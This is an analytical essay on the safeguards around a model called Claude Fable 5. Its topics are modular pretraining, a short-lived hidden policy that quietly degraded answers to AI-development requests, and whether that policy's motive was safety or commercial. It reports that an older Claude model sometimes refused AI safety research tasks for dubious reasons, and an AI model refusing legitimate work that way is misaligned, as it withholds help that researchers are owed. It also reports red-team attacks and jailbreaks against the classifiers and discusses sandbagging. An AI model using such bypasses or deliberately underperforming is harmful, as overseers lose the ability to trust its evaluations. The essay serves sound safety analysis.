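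Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects, each with its own module. They measure results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text about it as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training.

On children's stories with four removable topics, the ratio was 0.95 for topics left in and 0.94 for the remaining stories, almost the same as with filtering. For stories about a deadline, it fell to 0.61 when their module was turned off. The model can still predict much of such a story because it uses mostly the same language as any other.

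In another test, a fifth of the stories belonged to removable topics, and the ratio for the remaining stories was about 0.88 whether that fifth held 4 topics or 20. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the loss in general performance depends on how much of the data a developer sets aside. If so, confining most of biology would reduce general performance more than confining a few topics within it.

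With real data, an 800-million-parameter model kept virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate modules, and its general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The removal still held after retraining on about half a million tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many in their attacks.

### What a vetted user can get back

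| Method | Loss in neighbouring subjects | Loss in general ability | How a vetted user gets the ability back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | Slight to severe, depending on the training data | A second version trained without refusals |
| Filtering | Chemistry and biology first, if the filter is strict | None found outside the field | A second model, or documents supplied with the request |
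| Unlearning | Likely | Varies by method | The original model, if the developer keeps it |
| Confinement | Less than with a strict filter | Small | The same model with the module switched on |

Refusal training does the least damage to a model's knowledge of biology, but it can block biologists most often. It suits requests that nobody should make, because no legitimate users need an exemption. For dual-use work, it has the same problem as in the defence competition, where students could not prove they were authorised and the refusals were built into the model.

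Filtering is the hardest to reverse, but O'Brien and colleagues point out a workaround. A filtered model can still use hazardous information provided in its context, so a company could give only trusted users access to a database of restricted papers. A model that has only just read about a subject may well be worse at it than one trained on it, so this would restore facts more reliably than expertise.

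Modules are best suited to trusted access. Roland and colleagues criticise current trusted access schemes for working on whole models, so that a user gets either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations. A biosecurity laboratory could have a model with virology knowledge but no hacking skills, and a security firm could have the reverse. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to production models, and nobody has yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions like a chat assistant.

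### Small models and frontier models

The largest of these filtered or modular models has 6.9 billion parameters, and the one with the clearest results on neighbouring subjects has 254 million. Frontier models are far larger, and their behaviour could differ in either direction.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, and Roland and colleagues found the same for filtering and modules in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but both are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. An attacker cares about the absolute level. A larger model may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, and may be able to work out missing facts from what it knows of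 the neighbouring science.

Most of the tests also measure how well a model predicts text or answers multiple-choice questions, and Shilov and colleagues warn that this may not show what it can do in practice. This limitation matters for Fable 5 because the help that worried Anthropic relied largely on ordinary research skill, such as predicting whether a virus shell will assemble. Removing documents about known weapons would probably leave this skill intact. To remove it, a developer would have to filter or confine a large part of biology, and the gene therapist would lose the model's help too.

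## The restriction on AI development and the motives alleged for it

For frontier AI development, Anthropic at first combined a filter with a change to the model itself. A detector picked out the requests, as in cybersecurity. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse without telling the user. It did not block the requests or pass them to Opus 4.8.

The company dropped this version within two days of the launch, but critics already had their best evidence that the rule, presented as a safety measure, was protecting the company's business.

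### How the hidden version worked

The developer Jonathon Ready came across the passage in the system card and published it on his blog. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Besides pretraining pipelines and chip design, Anthropic gave the infrastructure for training on many machines at once as an example of what the rule covered. It also named some methods for weakening the answers:

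- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations while it runs, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the developer could then switch on for particular requests.

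These methods can make the model worse at using its knowledge without removing that knowledge. Doing this without side effects seems to have been difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning and show what the company calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress, but that finding doesn't measure how much worse the answers were.

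Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The two figures are more informative together. If those organisations accounted for all the weakened traffic and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, then Anthropic was weakening at least

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of what they received. AI developers probably use the model much more than the average customer does. At ten times the average, the share would be 3%. So a few research groups could have run into the intervention regularly while almost everybody else never met it.

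### Why Anthropic hid it, and what came next

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the explanation Anthropic gave when it reversed the policy. Users can find the boundary of a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to get right. An invisible safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

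The technical argument is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, and a rival who knew about it could look for it. The rival could give Fable 5 the same tasks twice, once openly as pretraining work and once disguised as ordinary programming, and compare the results. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 80% to 70%, about 290 tasks in each form would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large AI company can afford this test more easily than a graduate student can, so the firms that Anthropic worried about were also the most able to detect the weakening.

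Still, rivals would have needed to run several hundred tasks to learn whether one disguise worked, whereas with a visible notice they would have known after a single request. Secrecy would have slowed determined rivals, but it also left honest users with no practical way to check whether their requests were affected.

Since the reversal, this safeguard has worked as openly as the other three. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate from the revised system card without replacing it, and says only that the classifiers target a narrow area and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Outsiders therefore can't compare how many requests the visible version stops with how many the hidden one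 would have weakened. By September Anthropic counted this classifier among those with its lowest false-positive rates, though what counts as a false positive depends on what the company intends the rule to cover.

### What the secrecy damaged

A user who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had to wonder whether Anthropic had made it poor. Suppose that the model normally gives a bad answer one time in ten, and that a weakened answer is always bad. For the average user, with 0.03% of requests weakened, the chance that a given bad answer was a weakened one is

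0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.1) ≈ 0.3%.

Most users who suspected sabotage would have been wrong. But in an organisation where Anthropic weakened 30% of the answers, the same calculation implies that 81% of suspicions would have been correct. Users could not tell whether they were in such an organisation, so a low average rate of sabotage could not reassure them.

The damage was worse for people who evaluate models. Mint reported that some researchers complained the policy would make it harder to evaluate the model or trust its apparent abilities. An important use of such tests is to measure how much AI research a model can do by itself, because a model that can do a great deal might speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. An outside researcher running such a test on Fable 5 might have asked for exactly the help that Anthropic was weakening, so a low score could mean either that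 the model was safe in this respect or that Anthropic had weakened it.

Safety researchers also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. They worry that such a model could pass a safety evaluation it ought to fail. Anthropic's intervention would also have made a model perform below its ability, and a researcher who saw only the answers could not have told the two causes apart. Visible fallback mostly removes this problem, since a tester can discard the flagged answers or report them separately.

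In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calls a model that gets less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". That stretches the term, which usually describes a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and here the model did what Anthropic wanted. But the two look alike to a customer. The system card lists undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers among the ways a misaligned Claude could do serious harm. An engineer at such a company who noticed strange mistakes in Claude's work could not have known whether Anthropic's policy or misalignment had caused them.

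After the reversal, Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust more than an open restriction would have. He could now easily check whether the safeguards interrupted his own work. Others remained suspicious, as the accusations of sabotage in November showed. Anthropic disclosed the limits on AI-research skills that it trained into Fable 5.2, as it had disclosed the hidden safeguard in June. But users get no notice when a skill is missing, so a researcher who gets a weak answer in one of those areas must again guess whether the limits caused it.

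### Who reported being stopped

First-hand accounts of lost AI research are few and hard to interpret. Futurism quotes a post by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that moderation filters were already stopping its work on GPU inference (running finished models on graphics processors). In the same post, the firm complained that Anthropic would secretly degrade the model, so the post apparently dates from before the reversal, when the AI-development safeguard was invisible. If SemiAnalysis saw a notice, it probably came from the cybersecurity or distillation classifier. If it saw none, the firm was inferring a filter from the quality of the answers.

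Inference work was not among Anthropic's published examples either. But the company later said it wanted to protect the optimised software that gets full performance out of advanced chips, and inference work is close to that. So even if the AI-development safeguard was responsible, the block may have been deliberate.

A reader of Lambert's second post reported a clearer mistake. Fable 5 flagged the reader's question about why little work had followed a niche 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to break a task into smaller ones. Nothing in the question should have triggered the rule as Anthropic describes it, though the reader doesn't say which classifier flagged it. Another reader, who works on language models of genomes, would not even try to talk to Fable 5, a loss that flag rates don't include.

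Mint also mentions that the safeguards stopped some users from analysing Fable 5's own system card. The card discusses hacking, pathogens and model training at length, so any of several classifiers could have flagged it.

None of these accounts is clearly about alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The nearest documented case involves an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no classifier. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its February 2026 Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research tasks for dubious reasons. Anthropic found these refusals rare in ordinary use and easy to get around. Fable 5's restriction plausibly caught some alignment work too, because alignment researchers also train models and use much of the same code.

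Some evidence suggests that the rule left room for machine-learning work. FrontierSWE, the engineering benchmark on which Fable 5 came first, includes machine-learning research tasks such as designing a better procedure for updating a model's weights during training. The ranking is based on an average over 17 problems, so it doesn't prove that Fable 5 did well on those tasks, but it makes a general block on machine learning unlikely.

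### The case that the motive was commercial

Anthropic's contracts already barred customers from competing with it in this way before the safeguard existed. Kotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, points to the consumer terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products, and the usage policy, which bans distillation. Such clauses are hard to enforce because Anthropic first has to find out what a customer is building. The safeguard enforced them automatically, and Anthropic cited this as an advantage because the rivals "most willing to violate these terms" would no longer benefit. A heading in the company's chapter on model welfare refers to its "competitive use safeguards".

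A name in a heading doesn't prove a motive, and this one may only mean that the safeguards enforce the clause on competing use. Still, it is an odd name for a measure meant mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic also continued to use the model itself, and it describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before the release, including for research on model behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, thought this showed that Anthropic's aim was not to slow down AI that improves AI. In posts that Willison reproduces, he argued that a laboratory with that aim and the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while giving everybody else access. The most advanced model would then stop getting better and the others could catch up. Anthropic did the opposite. Howard doesn't want AI development to slow down himself, and his objection is that Anthropic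 is being inconsistent.

Will Brown, research lead at the AI startup Prime Intellect, drew a similar conclusion. In remarks Futurism quoted from WIRED, he said Anthropic seemed to be telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

Lambert objected to the unequal treatment of the four areas. He thought the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity were frustrating but consistent. He asked why frontier AI development did not get a visible classifier too, if it was dangerous in the same way. In his view, a company that put safety first would have delayed the release until it had one. He concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "market entrenchment tactics". Anthropic later answered his question by explaining that a visible classifier would have taken longer, but in doing so it conceded that it had preferred to launch rather than wait.

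The timing raised suspicion. Goldman reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch, and Mint describes a tight race with OpenAI for business customers and investors. A company about to sell shares has an interest in showing that competitors can't easily copy its best product.

The reasons Anthropic gave also changed. In the system card, it wrote about other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that two days later a spokesperson stressed national security. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. The column *Why Anthropic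 Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026) replies that this explanation "only goes so far", because the restriction covers anybody who builds a rival model, including open developers in the United States and Europe, who could also undercut Anthropic on price.

Some critics made related charges that are easy to confuse with this one:

- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify "monopolistic behavior". He was describing the damage to the credibility of AI safety, which is a different claim from saying that the argument is correct.
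- Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, suggested that being labelled "too dangerous" may be good marketing, according to Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026). His remark was about the label, not about the limits on AI research.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, was the critic who imagined the model going "a bit dumb" over Alzheimer's disease. His complaint was that concentrating such abilities in one place slows down science, whatever the motive.
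- Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, had predicted in April that only the companies that make the most powerful models would end up with access to them. The Decoder connects his prediction to the fact that Anthropic builds applications that compete with its own largest customers.

None of this amounts to a legal case. American antitrust law generally lets a company refuse to help its rivals, with narrow exceptions for firms with monopoly power. It would have been hard to argue that Anthropic held such power in June, when GPT-5.5 was only about a point behind Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, although the gap was larger on other tests. Lambert, one of the harshest critics, accepts that Anthropic was within its rights.

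The ban in the terms of service might do more harm to competition than the safeguard does. Anthropic says such bans are standard across the industry. If so, a startup that wants to train its own model can't avoid the ban by switching to another leading supplier. It would have to use open-weight models or do without.

### What can be said for Anthropic

Anthropic stated the concern before it began selling Fable 5. In the February report, it worried about speeding up other AI developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It judged the risks from its own models to be low, but called the possible acceleration of the whole field a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". The company therefore did not make up the concern in June to defend an unpopular policy. But it had the same commercial interests in February, and they may still have influenced what it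 believed.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that Anthropic may have understated a closely related danger, the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. Anthropic's report argued that this risk was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. If the danger is larger than Anthropic thought, there is more reason to restrict help with AI development, but also more reason for Anthropic to restrict itself.

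Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 could replace its researchers or had doubled the company's rate of progress for any sustained period. The company reported this as reassuring, and METR's external tests supported the finding. This makes the restriction harder to justify, because a model that gives its own developer only a limited boost presumably does the same for a careless rival. But a boost well short of a doubling could still matter, especially for a developer that is further behind and has more to learn from the model.

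Howard's argument also treats slowing the most advanced model and limiting the number of companies near it as a single goal. His rule would slow the most advanced model but help others catch up with it, so more companies, some of them careless, would end up with dangerous models. Anthropic's restriction does little to slow the most advanced model and is meant to keep the number of companies near it small. Somebody who mainly fears the next, more powerful model should therefore prefer Howard's rule, while somebody more worried about today's abilities in careless hands should prefer Anthropic's. But a market leader would also want to keep the number of its competitors small.

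Howard claims that under his rule the frontier would not advance "by definition". This is too strong, because the leading company's staff could still improve the model without using it, and a rival that did use it could overtake them. The rule would then apply to the rival instead, which again would slow progress rather than stop it.

Anthropic thinks its place at the frontier is good for the world. In the Risk Report, it argues that working with some of the most capable models gives it credibility with policymakers and lets it show that careful practices are workable. It doesn't want to preserve that position "at all costs", but it would regard losing it as losing a rare opportunity. On this view, protecting the company's lead is part of the safety plan, so Anthropic's behaviour is consistent, but its safety and competitive motives are very hard to separate, perhaps even for people inside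 the company.

Refusals also cost Anthropic money. Fable 5 was priced at twice the rate of the Opus models, and a customer whose requests keep falling back to Opus has little reason to pay double. The lost revenue is good evidence of sincerity in biology, where the blocks covered nearly the whole field and drove away paying users, but weak evidence in AI development, where Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of traffic. Under the hidden version, Anthropic would have lost even less, because customers still got an answer from Fable 5, and Kotlikov objects to charging them premium rates for degraded output.

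Anthropic also restricted its model in fields where it has little to gain from shutting others out. It doesn't compete with university virologists or security engineers, and it loses customers when engineers can't use Fable 5 to write exploits. So commercial advantage can't explain all of the restrictions. But the company may have had different reasons for different restrictions, so even if it blocked virology out of concern for safety, that doesn't prove it blocked work on pretraining pipelines for the same reason.

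Another defence compares Fable 5 with what people had before. Anthropic didn't have to release a model of this class to the public, and if it had not found safeguards it was willing to rely on, everybody would have stayed on Opus 4.8. A researcher who falls back to Opus 4.8 for some requests is no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released. This defence works well for the visible version of the restriction but fails for the hidden one, because a weakened answer could be worse than Opus 4.8's and the user would not know to switch. It also doesn't answer the charge about competition, because a rival laboratory cares how its tools compare with Anthropic's, not with its own tools from the month before.

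The restriction may be reaching the people Anthropic says it is aimed at. Claude was never officially available in China, but developers there routinely found ways to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the South China Morning Post that these developers might now find it nearly impossible to speed up their own model development with Anthropic's latest model. Chan made this prediction in the week of the launch, and it leaves open whether slower progress in China would make AI safer or only help American companies.

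### Distillation

The two motives overlap most on distillation, which means copying a strong model's abilities by using its answers. For a rival, this can be much cheaper than discovering those abilities through research. Anthropic explains its reasons for the other new classifiers in the launch post or the system card, but the system card doesn't separately explain the distillation classifier. In *AI Waves 13*, robotwave concludes that the filter "protects the business, not the public".

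A model distilled from Anthropic's comes without Anthropic's classifiers, and if its developer publishes the weights, users can remove any classifiers added to it. If distillation were easy, the restrictions on biology and hacking would matter less, because people could get similar abilities from the copy.

The other classifiers weaken this argument. Most requests to Fable 5 about exploits are already redirected to Opus 4.8, as nearly all biology requests were at launch. A rival who copied the model by collecting its answers would therefore gain mostly general reasoning and programming ability, and little of its specialised skill in those fields. These general abilities also help attackers, as the tests of biological research skill suggested, but ordinary customers pay for them too. So the classifier has a safety benefit, but it probably protects Anthropic's revenue more directly.

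Lambert hypothesizes that developers find distillation hard to prevent because stopping it completely might require making their models less intelligent, which would hurt sales. He thinks that Chinese laboratories use jailbreaks to extract reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, and that these traces are especially useful for training another model. He complains that Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for anyone to check the hypothesis. If he is right, a separate classifier is attractive because it lets Anthropic protect the traces without weakening the model for everybody. He has little sympathy with companies that want governments to act against rivals who only pay for ordinary answers.

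Kotlikov also calls Anthropic hypocritical because it trained its own models on other people's text from the open internet. This raises a fair question about who owes what to whom, but it doesn't help identify the motive, because a hypocritical company could still be right that copies of its model would be dangerous.

### Which facts separate the motives

A fact helps decide between two motives only if it is more likely under one than the other, so much of what the two sides cite is of little use.

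| Observed fact | Would a safety motive predict it? | Would a commercial motive predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The terms of service ban building any competing model | Only for careless developers | Yes |
| Anthropic uses the full model for its own research | Only if it trusts itself more than others | Yes |
| The AI-development rule has no exception for careful developers | No, unless checking them is too hard | Yes |
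| The rule targets pretraining and chip design, not most AI research | Yes | Yes |
| A classifier blocks distillation | Yes | Yes, more strongly |
| Vetted customers can get Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic made the safeguard visible after protests | Not clearly | Yes, to keep customers |
| Broad blocks cover biology and hacking | Yes | No |

The ban in the terms of service is a useful comparison because it is an ordinary commercial rule that protects Anthropic equally from careful and careless competitors. The AI-development safeguard does the same, which seems to me the most telling item in the table. Anthropic says it fears developers without adequate safeguards, yet a company with safeguards as good as Anthropic's own would still fall back to Opus.

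A classifier sees only the request and can't judge how careful the sender is. Anthropic could cite this in its defence, but it has the same difficulty in cybersecurity and biology, where it set up or promised programmes for vetted users. Lambert proposed a similar programme for AI research, with unrestricted access for academics and people at nonprofits, and thought the only valid reason for caution was the need to check who the customer is. Anthropic announced no such programme at launch. It has not argued that AI researchers are harder to vet than hospital laboratories, though they may be, since academics often publish their methods and any careless developer can then read them.

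Vetted access to Mythos 5 is little evidence of motive, because a company might offer it either to get the stronger model to defenders before attackers have it or to sell to large, reliable customers. Anthropic's call for an international mechanism to slow or pause AI development, which Mint dates to the week before the launch, is similarly ambiguous. It could reflect a sincere fear of acceleration, but a freeze would also benefit whichever company was ahead when it began.

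Safety was probably the main reason for the blocks on biology and hacking, while both safety and commercial interest probably shaped the rules on distillation and AI development. Commercial interest is a more plausible motive for those rules than for any of Fable 5's other safeguards. Anthropic's response once other companies sell equally capable models without the restriction on AI development will be better evidence of its motives than anything from June. A careless developer could then get the same help elsewhere, so the restriction would do little for safety, and keeping it would mainly serve to stop rivals from learning from Claude.

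## How well the restrictions hold against determined users

A restriction reduces misuse only if the people it targets can't easily get around it. Most of the published evidence on Fable 5 concerns hacking, where attackers can make money and so have a reason to keep trying.

### When nobody hides the aim

When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, the benchmark on building exploits for a browser component, the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The task was stated openly in these runs, which covered each of 41 known flaws ten times. The safeguards flagged a run after 27 turns on average, out of 300 allowed. In one turn, the model might run a command and read the result.

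A model can make real progress on an exploit in 27 turns, and the user keeps whatever it produces before the run is flagged. The benchmark divides the path to a finished exploit into 16 graded steps, starting with reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The model also receives the patch that fixes each flaw, so by turn 27 it could well have understood the flaw and triggered the crash. The 27-turn figure is an average, and a run flagged at turn 100 would probably have got much further than one flagged at turn 5.

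This head start may not help much. Opus 4.8 completed about 5.6 of the 16 steps by itself, compared with 10.8 for Mythos 5. If Anthropic measured that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, rather than inferring it from the flags, the stronger model's early turns add very little. Anthropic ran four other hacking tests with flagged requests blocked outright, and Fable 5 made no progress on them.

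These results measure coverage, which is how reliably the safeguards recognise an undisguised attack. Determined users will disguise theirs.

### Attackers who try to get through

In its internal test, Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards as an automated attacker. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short hacking task, and it could try again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, so the failures mostly reflect refusals and blocks, not a lack of skill.

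The improvement is large, but the tasks were mostly simple and, as Anthropic acknowledges, not representative of real attacks. Some were close to ordinary system administration, which is partly why the company doesn't consider the remaining 5% a serious weakness. But a skilled person might succeed where an automated attacker fails.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to try to bypass the safeguards, in two competitions run with the security firm Gray Swan. The public competition targeted Opus 4.8, with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts. Two succeeded, each on only one of the simpler tasks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The private competition used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

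The public attempts took less effort than their number suggests. Anthropic estimates that they took about 1,000 hours in total, which is about half a year's work for one person. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many can't have involved much thought.

The private result adds little evidence, because 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 successes at the public competition's success rate. Even if Fable 5 had been ten times easier to break than the public target, the expected number of successes would have been 0.4, and the chance of seeing none would still have been about 67%.

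Anthropic admits further limits. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't do much to automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5.

Professional testers at Trajectory Labs got further, getting Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on complex, realistic tasks "on our production system". That wording excludes the Firefox result, because the firm attacked a stand-in for the production system.

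### What the British government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received the final launch version of the safeguards and could test them as it liked. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days they extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. When Fable 5 was released, they couldn't yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, but they were working on changes that might achieve this.

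Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The safeguards therefore seem much better at stopping people who copy known methods than experts who develop new ones.

The institute warned against concluding from its results that the safeguards last about two days against experts. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so the days it spent don't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models. Some of that time went into learning to run the test, so a second attempt might be faster.

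Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In the institute's tests, they lasted a few hours on single questions. On long tasks, which worry Anthropic more, they had held for as long as the institute had tested them. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before launch, including the institute's, produced no universal jailbreak. That statement is consistent with the institute's account but omits the institute's partial success.

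### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

The bypass that led to the export controls, three days after the launch, was also partial. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers but only once wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into its safety margin. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

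Anthropic and several partners, Amazon among them, then began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Anthropic scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily other people could find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. The Amazon bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would be at or near the bottom of this scale.

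A scale like this is more useful than a count of jailbreaks, which would treat a trivial one and a dangerous one alike. But Anthropic would be grading failures of its own product, and the grades would depend heavily on its judgement of what existing tools can do. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level, so this claim doesn't rule out a jailbreak at the next level down, "high".

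### Slowing attackers until somebody notices

Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and laborious enough to catch in time. This depends on attackers continuing to trigger flags as they keep trying. Anthropic says some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so in June it decided to keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days.

A simple model shows why blocking and detection need each other. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and that each failed attempt gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability *c*. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being caught is

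*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*).

If *s* is 5%, the automated attacker's success rate on Fable 5, the attacker eventually succeeds about 34% of the time when *c* is 10% and about 10% of the time when *c* is 50%. If *s* is 57%, the rate on Opus 4.8, those figures rise to 93% and 73%. Better detection helps much less in the second case because a weak safeguard produces too few failed attempts for the company to notice.

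The values of *c* are invented, and the model assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody who is shut out stays out. An attacker with ten accounts that Anthropic can't link to each other would have ten chances, raising the 10% to over 60%.

This approach should work best against people who need to succeed many times. A criminal gang that attacks hundreds of companies has to keep using the model, and each use gives Anthropic another chance to notice. The approach should also deter casual users, who have neither the skill to develop a new jailbreak nor the patience to keep looking for one.

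The approach does much less against attackers who need to succeed only once. State hackers with a single target, or a well-funded team working on one pathogen, can pay for weeks of expert work and stop when they have what they need. Catching them afterwards might help an investigation but would not undo the harm. The approach also offers little protection when an attacker wants the answer to only one question.

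The cost of a jailbreak deters attackers only if it exceeds what they expect to gain from it. Suppose a jailbreak takes five days of an expert's time, at a cost of $10,000. A gang hoping for a ransom of $1 million would break even if the jailbreak raised its chance of getting the money by one percentage point. The jailbreak might not raise that chance at all if the gang had other tools that worked as well.

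How well restrictions hold also depends on how quickly the company fixes known weaknesses. Anthropic announced its classifier against the Amazon bypass 18 days after the government imposed export controls, and nobody outside the company could use Fable 5 during that time. If the model had stayed online, anyone who knew the bypass could have used it until the fix arrived. The government's review probably contributed as much to the delay as training the classifier did. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and in June it said it was creating a team to monitor such reports around the clock.

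Detection also burdens honest customers because it requires keeping their data, and businesses objected to the 30-day rule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system the company says gives customers complete privacy. If the new system makes it harder to connect suspicious requests over time, it will weaken security somewhat.

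### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1

The safeguards on Fable 5.1 are narrower than Fable 5's and interrupted defensive programming much less often. They let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, as those on Opus 5 already did, but still block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

Anthropic reran its automated attacker on a revised set of tasks, including ransomware, data theft and self-replicating programs, and found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5. In a separate test of coverage, the new classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples.

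Outside testers also found the safeguards hard to break. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked the model 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Trajectory Labs tested for about 74 hours and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

In four sessions, Trajectory Labs obtained a working exploit, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1 contributed the kind of material that Anthropic's rules permit. A more accurate classifier would not have prevented this, because it would have allowed the same material. A broader rule might have prevented it, but would also have denied that material to defenders. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1.

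### Whether breadth added robustness

Anthropic argues that the wide safety margin acts as a buffer. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers unlocks only requests that are probably harmless, and the attacker has to get considerably further to obtain dangerous help. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how wide the buffer needs to be.

Fable 5's safeguards have a broader rule and a stricter threshold than Opus 4.8's, Anthropic put more work into training them against attacks, and the underlying models differ. Any of these could account for much of the drop from 57% on Opus 4.8 to 5% on Fable 5, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

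Fable 5.1 provides better evidence. Anthropic narrowed the rule and robustness stayed about the same, which suggests that the block on searching source code had hindered defenders more than it hindered the attacks in the test. But Anthropic also updated the classifiers, and better detection may have offset any protection lost by narrowing the rule. The test also measured whether an attacker could complete an attack, whereas the new rule mainly makes it easier to find flaws.

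Models described as "comparably robust" could also differ in how well they resist misuse. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one, at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need about 430 independent attempts on each model. It ran the test eight times per model, and repeated runs on the same tasks provide less information than independent attempts.

A clean comparison would test two classifiers on the same model, both equally large and equally well trained against attacks. One would enforce a domain-wide rule, and the other would block only clearly harmful tasks. The same attackers would spend the same number of hours on each, trying to complete tasks that both rules forbid. Breadth would have made the safeguards more robust if the attackers succeeded less often against the domain-wide rule. Equal success rates would mean that the extra blocks did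 not help against these attacks.

The testers would also have to test the narrow rule at a threshold strict enough that it blocked as many harmless requests as the broad rule. It might then resist attacks just as well, while blocking harmless requests from different people.

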